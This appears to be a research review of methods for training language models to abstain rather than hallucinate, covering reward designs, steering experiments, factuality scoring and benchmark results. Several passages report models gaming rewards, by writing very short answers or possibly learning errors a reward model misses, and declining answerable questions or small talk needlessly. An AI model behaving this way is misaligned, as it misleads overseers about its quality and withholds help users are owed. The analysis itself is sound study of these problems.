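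Part of the explanation may be how training scales rewards. A common method called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose a model abstains four times and gives one wrong answer. The wrong answer counts as −2, whether the penalty for errors is 1 or 100. A right answer in its place would count as +2. Because the division removes the size of the penalty, the model learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

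*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for groups in which answers are rare. Similar arithmetic could explain the abrupt drop at −0.9. In a group with only errors and abstentions, the program uses only the fact that abstaining scored higher, not the size of the difference.

Che and colleagues also describe a way in which training can slide towards silence:

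1. The model begins by answering almost everything, and errors cost so much that it loses points on average.
2. Training lowers its probability of answering. The model judges all questions partly through the same internal settings, so the change also affects questions that it can answer.
3. The strength of each further correction is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of answering. This is 0.25 when *p* is one half and only about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. A model that hardly ever answers gets almost no evidence that some of its answers would have been right.
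4. Developers usually add a pull back towards the original model to prevent drastic changes, but this pull contains the same factor and fades at the same time.

The average reward climbs from below zero to zero, which looks like progress. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training made the model stop answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps. A 7-billion-parameter model later started answering again, but that result comes from a single training run.

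The proofs don't fully cover an ordinary language model, because they assume a simpler structure. They also predict that models will move towards answering nothing, whereas Zhang's TruthRL models settled at between 19% and 92% coverage, depending on the model and the questions. The theory may explain why the models answer fewer questions, but not why they settle at those levels.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues train the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The reward for the report is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A confidence of 0.7 therefore gets 0.91 for a right answer and 0.51 for a wrong one. On average, this reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. Right answers get an additional reward. The developer applies a confidence cutoff only when the model is in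 use, so the decision to abstain is not part of the training, as in Zhang's method. In their experiments, this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

### Reinforced hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did get different answer rates from different penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They first told eleven leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for an error. Even when the penalty was 100 points, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. The researchers then trained smaller models with the penalty as part of the reward, a method they call reinforced hesitation.

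The table shows three copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems, per 100 problems.

| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 prevented five errors and lost one right answer. Raising it from 1 to 10 prevented only 3.5 more errors and lost about 25 more right answers, or about seven for each error prevented. The strictest copy is therefore the better choice only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

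These penalties may have worked because Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so the size of the penalty still affects training. But they also used mathematics and logic problems instead of factual questions, and a model may recognize a failed derivation more easily than a false memory.

The logic problems were about islands where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. With a penalty of 20, a model learned to abstain on everything, much as Che and colleagues would predict. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps, but on only 10% of them by step 300, when it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. A model can therefore temporarily stop answering most questions while it learns when to answer.

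Many of the abstentions were also reversible. When a copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on a logic puzzle, the researchers asked it again, and random variation sometimes led it to a solution. Asking again raised its share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Each mathematics problem went first to the strictest copy, then to more lenient ones until one answered. The chain got 90% right, slightly better than the copy that always answered, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. This recovered the correct answers lost to abstention but gave up most of the caution. The last copy in the chain hardly ever abstains, so most of the remaining 10% must have been wrong answers.

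### Questions that nobody could answer

A model can also make up information that is missing from the question. One problem requires the value of x² + y but does not define y, so a model can give a number only by making y up. For such questions, abstaining is more useful if the model also identifies what is missing.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to say when it does not know. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scored 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model correctly identified the missing information. On an answerable question, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1. The table shows the results in percent.

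| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Trained without the penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |

The copy in the third row is a better comparison than the original model for measuring how much performance a model loses by learning to abstain, because it had the same kind of training without the unanswerable questions. It gave ten more right answers per 100 than the model trained to abstain. It may have had more practice on answerable questions, which would account for some of the difference. Liang and colleagues conclude that their model preserved its performance on answerable questions because they compare it with the original, which did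 worse.

Abstain-R1 was poor at choosing which answerable questions to decline. It abstained on 20 more of every 100 than that copy did, and gave about 10 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones. Withholding 20 answers at random would have been only somewhat worse, with about 13 or 14 right ones lost. Abstain-R1 also correctly declined 64 more of every 100 unanswerable questions, and for most of those it could explain what was missing. That is a good trade for a tool whose users often leave out information, but a poor one if most questions are complete.

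The size of the loss depends on the reward. When the reward did not penalize needless abstention, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered (last row).

### Abstaining because the prompt suggests it

A model may also abstain for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on logic questions whose answer was always true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell an average of 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation. Adding the same option to questions that already had four possible answers made little difference.

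They then replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and the models chose these almost as often. One response read, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". That is a plausible way to interpret a third option that is neither true nor false, but the result shows that having a third option mattered more than what it was called.

When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the true-or-false questions they had declined. Guessing alone would get half right, so if the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to only about a third of these questions. Ling and colleagues take the result as evidence that the models could answer questions they had declined, but on this estimate, most of the abstentions replaced guesses, which is what honest abstention is supposed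 to do.

The needless third is still a loss. According to an automatic check, in about 41% of the abstentions the model had reached the right answer in its written reasoning before choosing "Unknown". The effect appeared mainly after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and it was weaker in larger Gemma 4 models.

Steering can cause even more obviously misplaced abstention. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity on answerable and unanswerable questions and extracted a shared "abstention direction". Adding this direction made three models abstain on 88–93% of trivia questions they had previously answered. They also declined 64–90% of conversational openers, up from 8–14%. Small talk requires almost no knowledge, so the direction seems to represent a general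 tendency to hold back as well as doubt about facts. Steering in the opposite direction made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Some of the induced abstentions contained new falsehoods. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), a steered Gemma model replied that it was a trick question because neither man had children. Counting this response as an abstention would make fabrication appear to fall when it had increased.

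The number of abstentions can also depend on the scoring rule. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), steering with an internal feature for unfamiliar names raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400. An older rule, which matched particular strings of text, gave a count of 369 for the same steered responses.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) found that models have some usable information about their own doubt, which could help them avoid these failures. The study tested ten models from five families on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

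Before a model writes its first word, it scores every word it could begin with. The researchers compared the highest score for a word that would begin an answer with the highest score for one that would begin an abstention. The gap between them correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. It was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, but often not small enough for the models to abstain, so they still typically answered about 30% of them.

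To find out which parts of a model produce the gap, Nguyen and colleagues attached to each component an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to make the model answer answerable questions and abstain on the others. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them all, and found that typically about 5% resisted. The components that pushed the model towards answering were mostly in earlier layers. Those that pushed it towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

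Simply strengthening one side exchanged one kind of error for the other. The table gives the results for moderate changes.

| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Stronger push to answer | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Stronger push to abstain | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Unexpectedly, removing the components that encourage answering made the models much worse at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so those components also carry information about whether an answer is possible. Training that suppressed them indiscriminately could damage a model's ability to tell when it should abstain.

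Nguyen and colleagues got better results by reading the circuit's components without changing them. They trained a separate small neural network to decide from the components' contributions whether the model should answer. The network wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% for the model's own preference, and overall accuracy rose from about 69% to 81%. The model already contained the information needed to abstain more accurately but combined it badly. The unanswerable questions in the study were limited to those that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so the results don't show that the network would detect a false birthday.

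Even for ordinary errors, lowering a model's general confidence suppresses right answers along with wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment that used steering to change how confident Gemma 3 27B was in its answers. At the most cautious setting, the model answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the boldest setting, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. The cautious setting therefore produced about 30 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

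### Losses that come with abstaining and losses that don't

Confidence estimates are imperfect, so every method of abstaining withholds some right answers, and it withholds more as it becomes stricter. This loss comes from abstaining itself, but better estimates make it smaller.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a better estimate of whether an answer is right can help. The researchers left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge them. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. That is about 11 more right answers per 100 questions, with no more wrong ones. Training the model itself to abstain gave no consistent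 improvement, though that training used only 504 questions.

The selector did worse on another question set, NQ-Open, where it still beat the simple filter but scored lower than it would have by abstaining every time. The researchers had set its confidence scale using TriviaQA and did not adjust it for NQ-Open. Selecting answers afterwards therefore also has a weakness, because a confidence estimate that works for one kind of question may not work for another.

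Other losses come from the method, since some methods avoid them. Llama lost far more right answers when trained on relabelled examples than when trained with a three-way reward, although its coverage was about the same. Building the decision whether to answer into the model fixes its answer rate. Steering makes a model decline small talk when the direction used does more than represent missing knowledge.

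A model trained to abstain also stops writing its guess when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues added a confidence cutoff to a model they had already trained with TruthRL. The cutoff could make the model more cautious but could not recover answers the model had never written. With selective answering, the program keeps the hidden answer and could still show it to the user as "perhaps 15 June, but I'm not sure".

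These experiments mostly don't measure the value of a guess marked as uncertain. Zhang's study instructs its AI judge to count a wrong answer as an error even if it begins with "I think". Marking guesses doesn't improve a model's score under this grading, so the only useful options are to answer or to withhold the answer. These studies therefore show how many right answers are lost when models withhold their guesses. A model that labelled its guesses instead could lose fewer.

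## Training long answers to be factual without making them thin

A model asked only for someone's birthday has to answer or abstain, but a model writing a biography can leave out the birthday and keep the rest. Training against fabrication can therefore make long answers less detailed even if the model never says "I don't know".

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (2023) introduced the usual way of scoring long answers. A program splits the answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information, and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The answer's precision is the share of claims the source supports. A later method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results.

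Suppose two models answer the same question:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 20 |
| True | 5 | 17 |
| False | 0 | 3 |
| Precision | 100% | 85% |

The short answer has higher precision, but the long one gives the reader 12 more true claims. The long answer is better unless a false claim does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its precision by writing fewer facts.

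VeriScore therefore also measures recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by an expected number, K, and capped at 100%. It combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR/(P + R). If K is 20, the short answer scores 40% and the long one 85%. If K is 5, both have full recall, so the short answer scores 100% and the long one 92%. K is usually the median number of supported claims across the models in a comparison, so adding a model can change the scores of all the others.

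Neither measure shows whether an answer contains the right facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that the method gives every fact equal weight, so a scientist's home town counts as much as her main discovery. Claims can also be true separately but misleading together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a man from American football. The paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men.

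### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering factual questions. After some training on examples, they used a reward with three parts. An answer with F supported claims out of T earned

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

The first term is roughly precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights on detail and preference.

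In the example above, the short answer scores 0.83 on the first term and the long one scores 0.81. If λ is 0.1, adding the detail term raises the scores to 1.01 for the short answer and 1.10 for the long one, so the long answer now ranks higher.

The table shows averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

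| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

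Rewarding precision alone made the answers here less helpful, though not thin, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this worse. The preference term fixed the problem, and the main model used that term without a separate reward for detail.

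The form of the first term may explain why the answers didn't shrink. An answer with one true claim out of one scores only 0.5, while an answer with 20 out of 20 scores 0.95, so the "precision" reward also favours longer answers.

The main model's win rate varied from 65% on one set of questions to 47% on another, where its supported claims had more than doubled. All six sets asked for facts, so the results don't show how training affected the model's coding or fiction, if at all.

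### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A response earned 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. With a perfect checker, the five-claim answer and "I don't know" would both earn 1, while the 20-claim answer would earn 0.

This reward seems to encourage thin answers, and the model did exploit it by writing very short ones when the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour was too weak. A stronger penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if the model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability.

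The table compares this reward with one based on the share of supported claims, both applied to Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Original | Share of claims | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| AlpacaEval (judged helpfulness) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
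| Average of ten ability tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the answers lost about 16 false claims and almost no true ones. The training also hadn't erased the knowledge that the model left out. When the researchers told it to guess on short questions, it was as accurate as before.

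The smaller Qwen3-4B gave similar results. Its share of false claims fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, and its average ability score from 58.7 to 58.2. Both models became slightly worse at following explicit instructions.

The share-of-claims reward made answers much less helpful, but it lacked the preference term Meta used. The result therefore agrees with Meta's finding about rewarding precision alone and isn't evidence against Meta's full reward. The ten ability tests slightly understate side effects, because the researchers used them to decide when to stop training. The tests covered instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, but included no separate test of creative writing.

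### Keeping doubtful ideas out of the final answer

A model can also include a doubtful claim in its reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable ones. To create the training examples, they checked the claims in each step against search results and had GPT-5 remove or soften the parts of the answer that depended on unreliable steps.

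In Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. Further training with a larger model as teacher raised recall to 76.8% and lowered precision slightly, to 69.7%. The method made answers about 63% shorter but reasoning only about 12% shorter, so the model still explored a lot that it didn't state. The drop in recall may understate how much detail was lost, because an answer with twice the expected number of true claims could lose half of them and still have a recall of 100%.

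*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) attaches a confidence estimate to each claim. If users saw those estimates, a model could keep a doubtful detail and mark it as doubtful.

### Checklists and creative writing

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two leading models write a checklist of points for each question, so that they could reward an answer for covering what the question asks for. They then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards. The strictest gave an answer 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. The combined reward gave a weight of 0.5 to full support, 0.4 to the checklist and 0.1 to a judge's preference, so an answer with one unsupported sentence could still earn credit for the other two.

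They also tested creative writing, measured by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to one from a fixed competitor.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist covered | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 10.8% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 29.2% |

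Rewarding support alone halved the creative-writing wins, while the combined reward improved on the original model in all three columns.

The drop in coverage from 45.9% to 33.4% probably overstates the real loss. One of the four benchmarks behind it asks for biographies without any source documents. The original model covered about 39% of the checklist there, but every trained version covered 4% or 5%, even the one rewarded only for coverage. Such a uniform drop suggests a measurement problem. On the other three benchmarks, coverage fell only from 48% to 43%. A second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gives better evidence of thinning, since its coverage on those three fell from 47% to 29%.

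Checklists can cause the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that a reward for coverage alone can allow a lot of low-quality content, and instead rewards both coverage and precision. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also pairs a checklist of facts with a measure of whether the claims are true. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models working from supplied documents can also earn a reward for faithfulness by copying those documents.

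Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained Qwen3-4B on both summaries and creative writing. Their reward model checked each response for passages that the source didn't support, and a response could earn credit for writing quality only if the reward model found none. Training began with mostly creative prompts and ended with mostly factual ones. The last two columns show scores on Arena-Hard's creative requests and its difficult general requests.

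| Training | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative writing | Difficult requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Against hallucination only | 0.7% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| For writing quality only | 24.3% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

The hallucination figures may be too optimistic, because the same reward model was used to train these systems and to score them. In a separate test on human-labelled summaries, it detected only 61% of those containing hallucinations, so the trained models may have learned to make errors it misses. The reward model also learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard, the benchmark that supplied the creative-writing test.

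Training only against hallucination hurt creative writing in both studies, but the models didn't necessarily lose the ability to invent. In HARPO, the model trained this way had no creative prompts in its training and quickly learned to write shorter responses. Its stories may have become shorter too, and a judge may have liked them less for it. Neither study measured how varied the stories were.

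### What happened when others repeated the training

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the best results. Luo, Peng and colleagues applied each of the 2025 rewards to Qwen3-8B. Precision rose from 60.2% to only 60.3% with Meta's reward and to 62.7% with the all-or-nothing one. In Llama-3.1-8B, precision hardly changed, but recall rose from 68% to about 81% with either reward.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods, including Meta's, and didn't fully succeed with any of them. On a common set of tests, none substantially improved on the untrained model. However, the researchers gave Meta's method only about a tenth of its original training. Precision rose by one to three points and answers lost one or two supported claims, which neither confirms nor refutes the published result.

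A method called FLAME reportedly improved factuality without making answers less helpful. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it, factuality improved, but a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinarily trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. They had to replace some unreleased components, which may explain part of the gap.

They also found that training a model on short questions with a method called FAITH cut its average biography from 274 words to three. That model had the highest precision of any model on biographies, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer.

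FactAlign, an older method, did better. Its released version made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without part of the original data, its score fell.

Some of these differences may come from the scoring. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search doesn't find evidence for it. Training on such scores could teach a model to leave out obscure but true details, which are often the ones a reader couldn't easily find elsewhere.

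### How much of the trade-off is necessary

The Qwen3-8B biographies refute the claim that a model must lose true details or helpfulness whenever it makes fewer false claims. They don't show that the loss stays small as errors become rarer. More than two-thirds of the original model's claims in those biographies were false, so training could remove many errors before it had to remove much that was true. Even after training, more than a third of the model's claims in long answers were false. Removing most of those might sacrifice far more true detail or helpfulness, because the remaining errors may be harder for the model to distinguish from true claims.

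For creative writing, training with the combined rewards improved both accuracy and judged quality over the original models, so those models still had room to improve on one without getting worse on the other. But training for writing quality or checklist coverage alone produced much higher creative scores than the combined rewards did (43.4 versus 27.5 in HARPO). Some of that gap may come from the amount of training on creative writing, since the combined training also included summaries, so the gap doesn't measure how much rewarding accuracy by itself lowers creative scores.

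## How often released models guess, and what users want

Outside testers can measure how often a released chatbot guesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, does this with AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without search or other tools.

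### What the "hallucination rate" measures

The company's best-known figure from this test is the "hallucination rate". It takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and gives the share on which the model answered anyway:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it answered 6 of the 10 questions it didn't get right, although it got only 6% of all the questions wrong. A second model that gets 40 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 42 has a rate of 18/60, or 30%, which is half the first model's rate even though it gave three times as many wrong answers.

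The rate is still useful as a rough measure of how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. But it doesn't separate guesses from errors learned from bad sources, and it can fall when a model withholds right answers. If the first model declined 30 of the questions it now gets right, it would have 60 right, 34 declined and still 6 wrong, but its rate would drop from 60% to 15%.

Other companies use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model that month.

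### The figures for autumn 2026

The table converts the rates into counts per 100 questions for four recent models. "Max" and "high" are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
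|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | at least 65 | at most 21 | at most 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Artificial Analysis published the accuracy of the two Gemini models. The figures for Opus follow from its net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are rough limits, based on the company's statement that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

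Opus gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if an error does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon, the more cautious Gemini model, gives only 2 or 3 fewer wrong answers than Carbon, the other one, and 10 fewer right answers. Argon is therefore the better choice only if an error does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

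These differences don't show how many right answers each model withheld. Carbon may have declined questions it could have answered correctly, or it may have been able to answer fewer correctly than Opus.

The rates also differ between versions of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% on the older version in September, compared with 4% on the new version a month later. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. The new questions may have suited Argon better, or Google may have changed the model in between.

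### Whether cautious models are weaker overall

Carbon rarely guesses but does well on other tasks, which suggests that guessing isn't tied to general ability. On its release on 28 October, it took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and knowledge. It scored 59, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5, which had led the day before with 58.

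Part of that lead came from Carbon's caution, however. A low hallucination rate makes up 5% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Carbon's rate was 39 percentage points lower than Opus's, which is worth about two points on the index, while Carbon led by only one. Without this component, Opus would probably have stayed slightly ahead. The gap would still have been very small, so Carbon's caution doesn't seem to have come with a large general weakness.

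A model can also guess often and still score high. GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the index in mid-November, even with its rate of 59%. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third, one point above Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Comparisons between successive models from the same company give mixed evidence on whether guessing less reduces accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Argon, by contrast, was five points less accurate than Google's previous large model, though it scored 23 points higher on the index used at the time. Neither comparison isolates the effect of guessing less, because a new model also differs in size, data and training. A new model could know more, which would make up for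 the right answers it withholds by being more cautious.

A model that is good at little else can also have a very low rate. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had measured was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The index doesn't include fiction, so Carbon's high score doesn't show whether less guessing makes a model's stories duller.

### A question about copper horse armour

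AA-Omniscience doesn't distinguish between questions a model could have answered and those it had no means of answering. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) does, using the video game *Minecraft*, whose developers keep adding items that players document on a public wiki. The researchers gave models access to the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and wrote 700 questions answerable from those pages and 300 that depended on pages created later.

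One of the 300 asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armour until July 2025. The older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Three models responded in different ways:

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. It replied that the text didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed.
- Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points. It added that golden horse armour provides 7.
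- Llama 3.3 70B, which answered without access to the wiki, stated that copper horse armour provides 8 points.

Thakur and colleagues call the second kind of reply a premise denial, in which the model says part of the question is false without being able to know that. They reserve "confabulation" for the third kind. But a premise denial is also a confabulation in the broader sense, because it fills a gap with an ungrounded claim that something doesn't exist. It is easy to mistake for caution because the model seems to be correcting the user.

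Scoring premise denials is difficult because some questions contain false premises, which a good answer points out. A model needs to distinguish "this is false" from "I have no record of this". Training that rewards it for correcting users could lead it to confuse the two if the examples include only false premises.

### What made models admit ignorance

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 40 combinations. Across these combinations, models without the wiki abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions on average. When a search program supplied five passages from the older wiki, the average rose to 56.4%. The passages didn't contain the answers, but they showed what the wiki covered, which may have made gaps easier for models to detect.

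When models could ask for up to two further rounds of passages, their abstention rate on the unanswerable questions fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable ones rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. A related fact can make a good hypothesis, but the model presented this one as the answer.

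Larger models were more accurate on answerable questions but not clearly better at abstaining. Among the 20 models with published weights, size had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy and −0.24 with abstention. The second correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. A modest link in either direction is still possible, but the study gives no reason to expect that making models bigger will stop them from guessing.

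The table shows that models with access to the wiki balanced the two tasks differently. Accuracy covers all answerable questions, and a declined question scores zero.

| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 78.7% | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 96.0% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 95.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
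| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning on | 99.9% | 76.3% | 15.6% |

With reasoning off, Gemma 4 abstained on nearly as many unanswerable questions as Gemini did and still attempted far more of the answerable ones. This suggests a model can often abstain on unanswerable questions without abstaining on too many answerable ones. But Gemma 4 31B had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to check the questions. They kept an unanswerable question only if Gemma judged that the older pages didn't answer it.

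Declining was also reasonable for some questions in the second column. In about 9% of cases, the search failed to find the passage the researchers had used to write the question, so an honest model without the fact in memory should have declined.

### When guesses about new items were right

Guessing produced some right answers. Thakur and colleagues asked models the 300 unanswerable questions without the wiki to find out whether any had seen the newer pages in training. GPT-OSS 120B attempted nearly all of them and scored 19.8%. Its training data predates the new pages, so the researchers conclude that its correct answers were guesses based on older rules of the game. For example, a player who knows which enchantments work on iron tools can make a sensible guess about copper ones.

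This is a benefit of filling gaps, since a model that abstained on everything would have scored zero. Guessing also made the model wrong about four times as often as it was right. It could have made the same guesses while stating that it was assuming copper worked like iron.

DeclineCraft gives no credit for that option. A correct abstention must acknowledge missing knowledge and contain no unsupported answer. The reply "I have no record of copper armour, but it might provide 4 points" would therefore probably fail, though it could be the most useful one for someone planning to ride past skeletons.

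### The effect of reasoning

Without the wiki, turning on reasoning made eight of the 13 models significantly less likely to abstain, by an average of 14 percentage points, and made none significantly more likely to. Many of the lost abstentions became premise denials. With the wiki, the effect varied by model. For Qwen3 30B, reasoning lowered the abstention rate from 49.0% to 11.4% without the wiki but raised it from 44.7% to 60.5% with it. Reasoning may help a model detect that information is missing from a text it has been given, but also help it justify responding when the information is missing from its own memory.

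The result without the wiki depends on how one counts premise denials. A more lenient rule that treats them as abstentions changes the findings about reasoning, but those about searching still hold. The prompt also didn't warn models that the game might contain items newer than their training data. A one-sentence warning might have prevented many of the denials, but Thakur and colleagues didn't test one.

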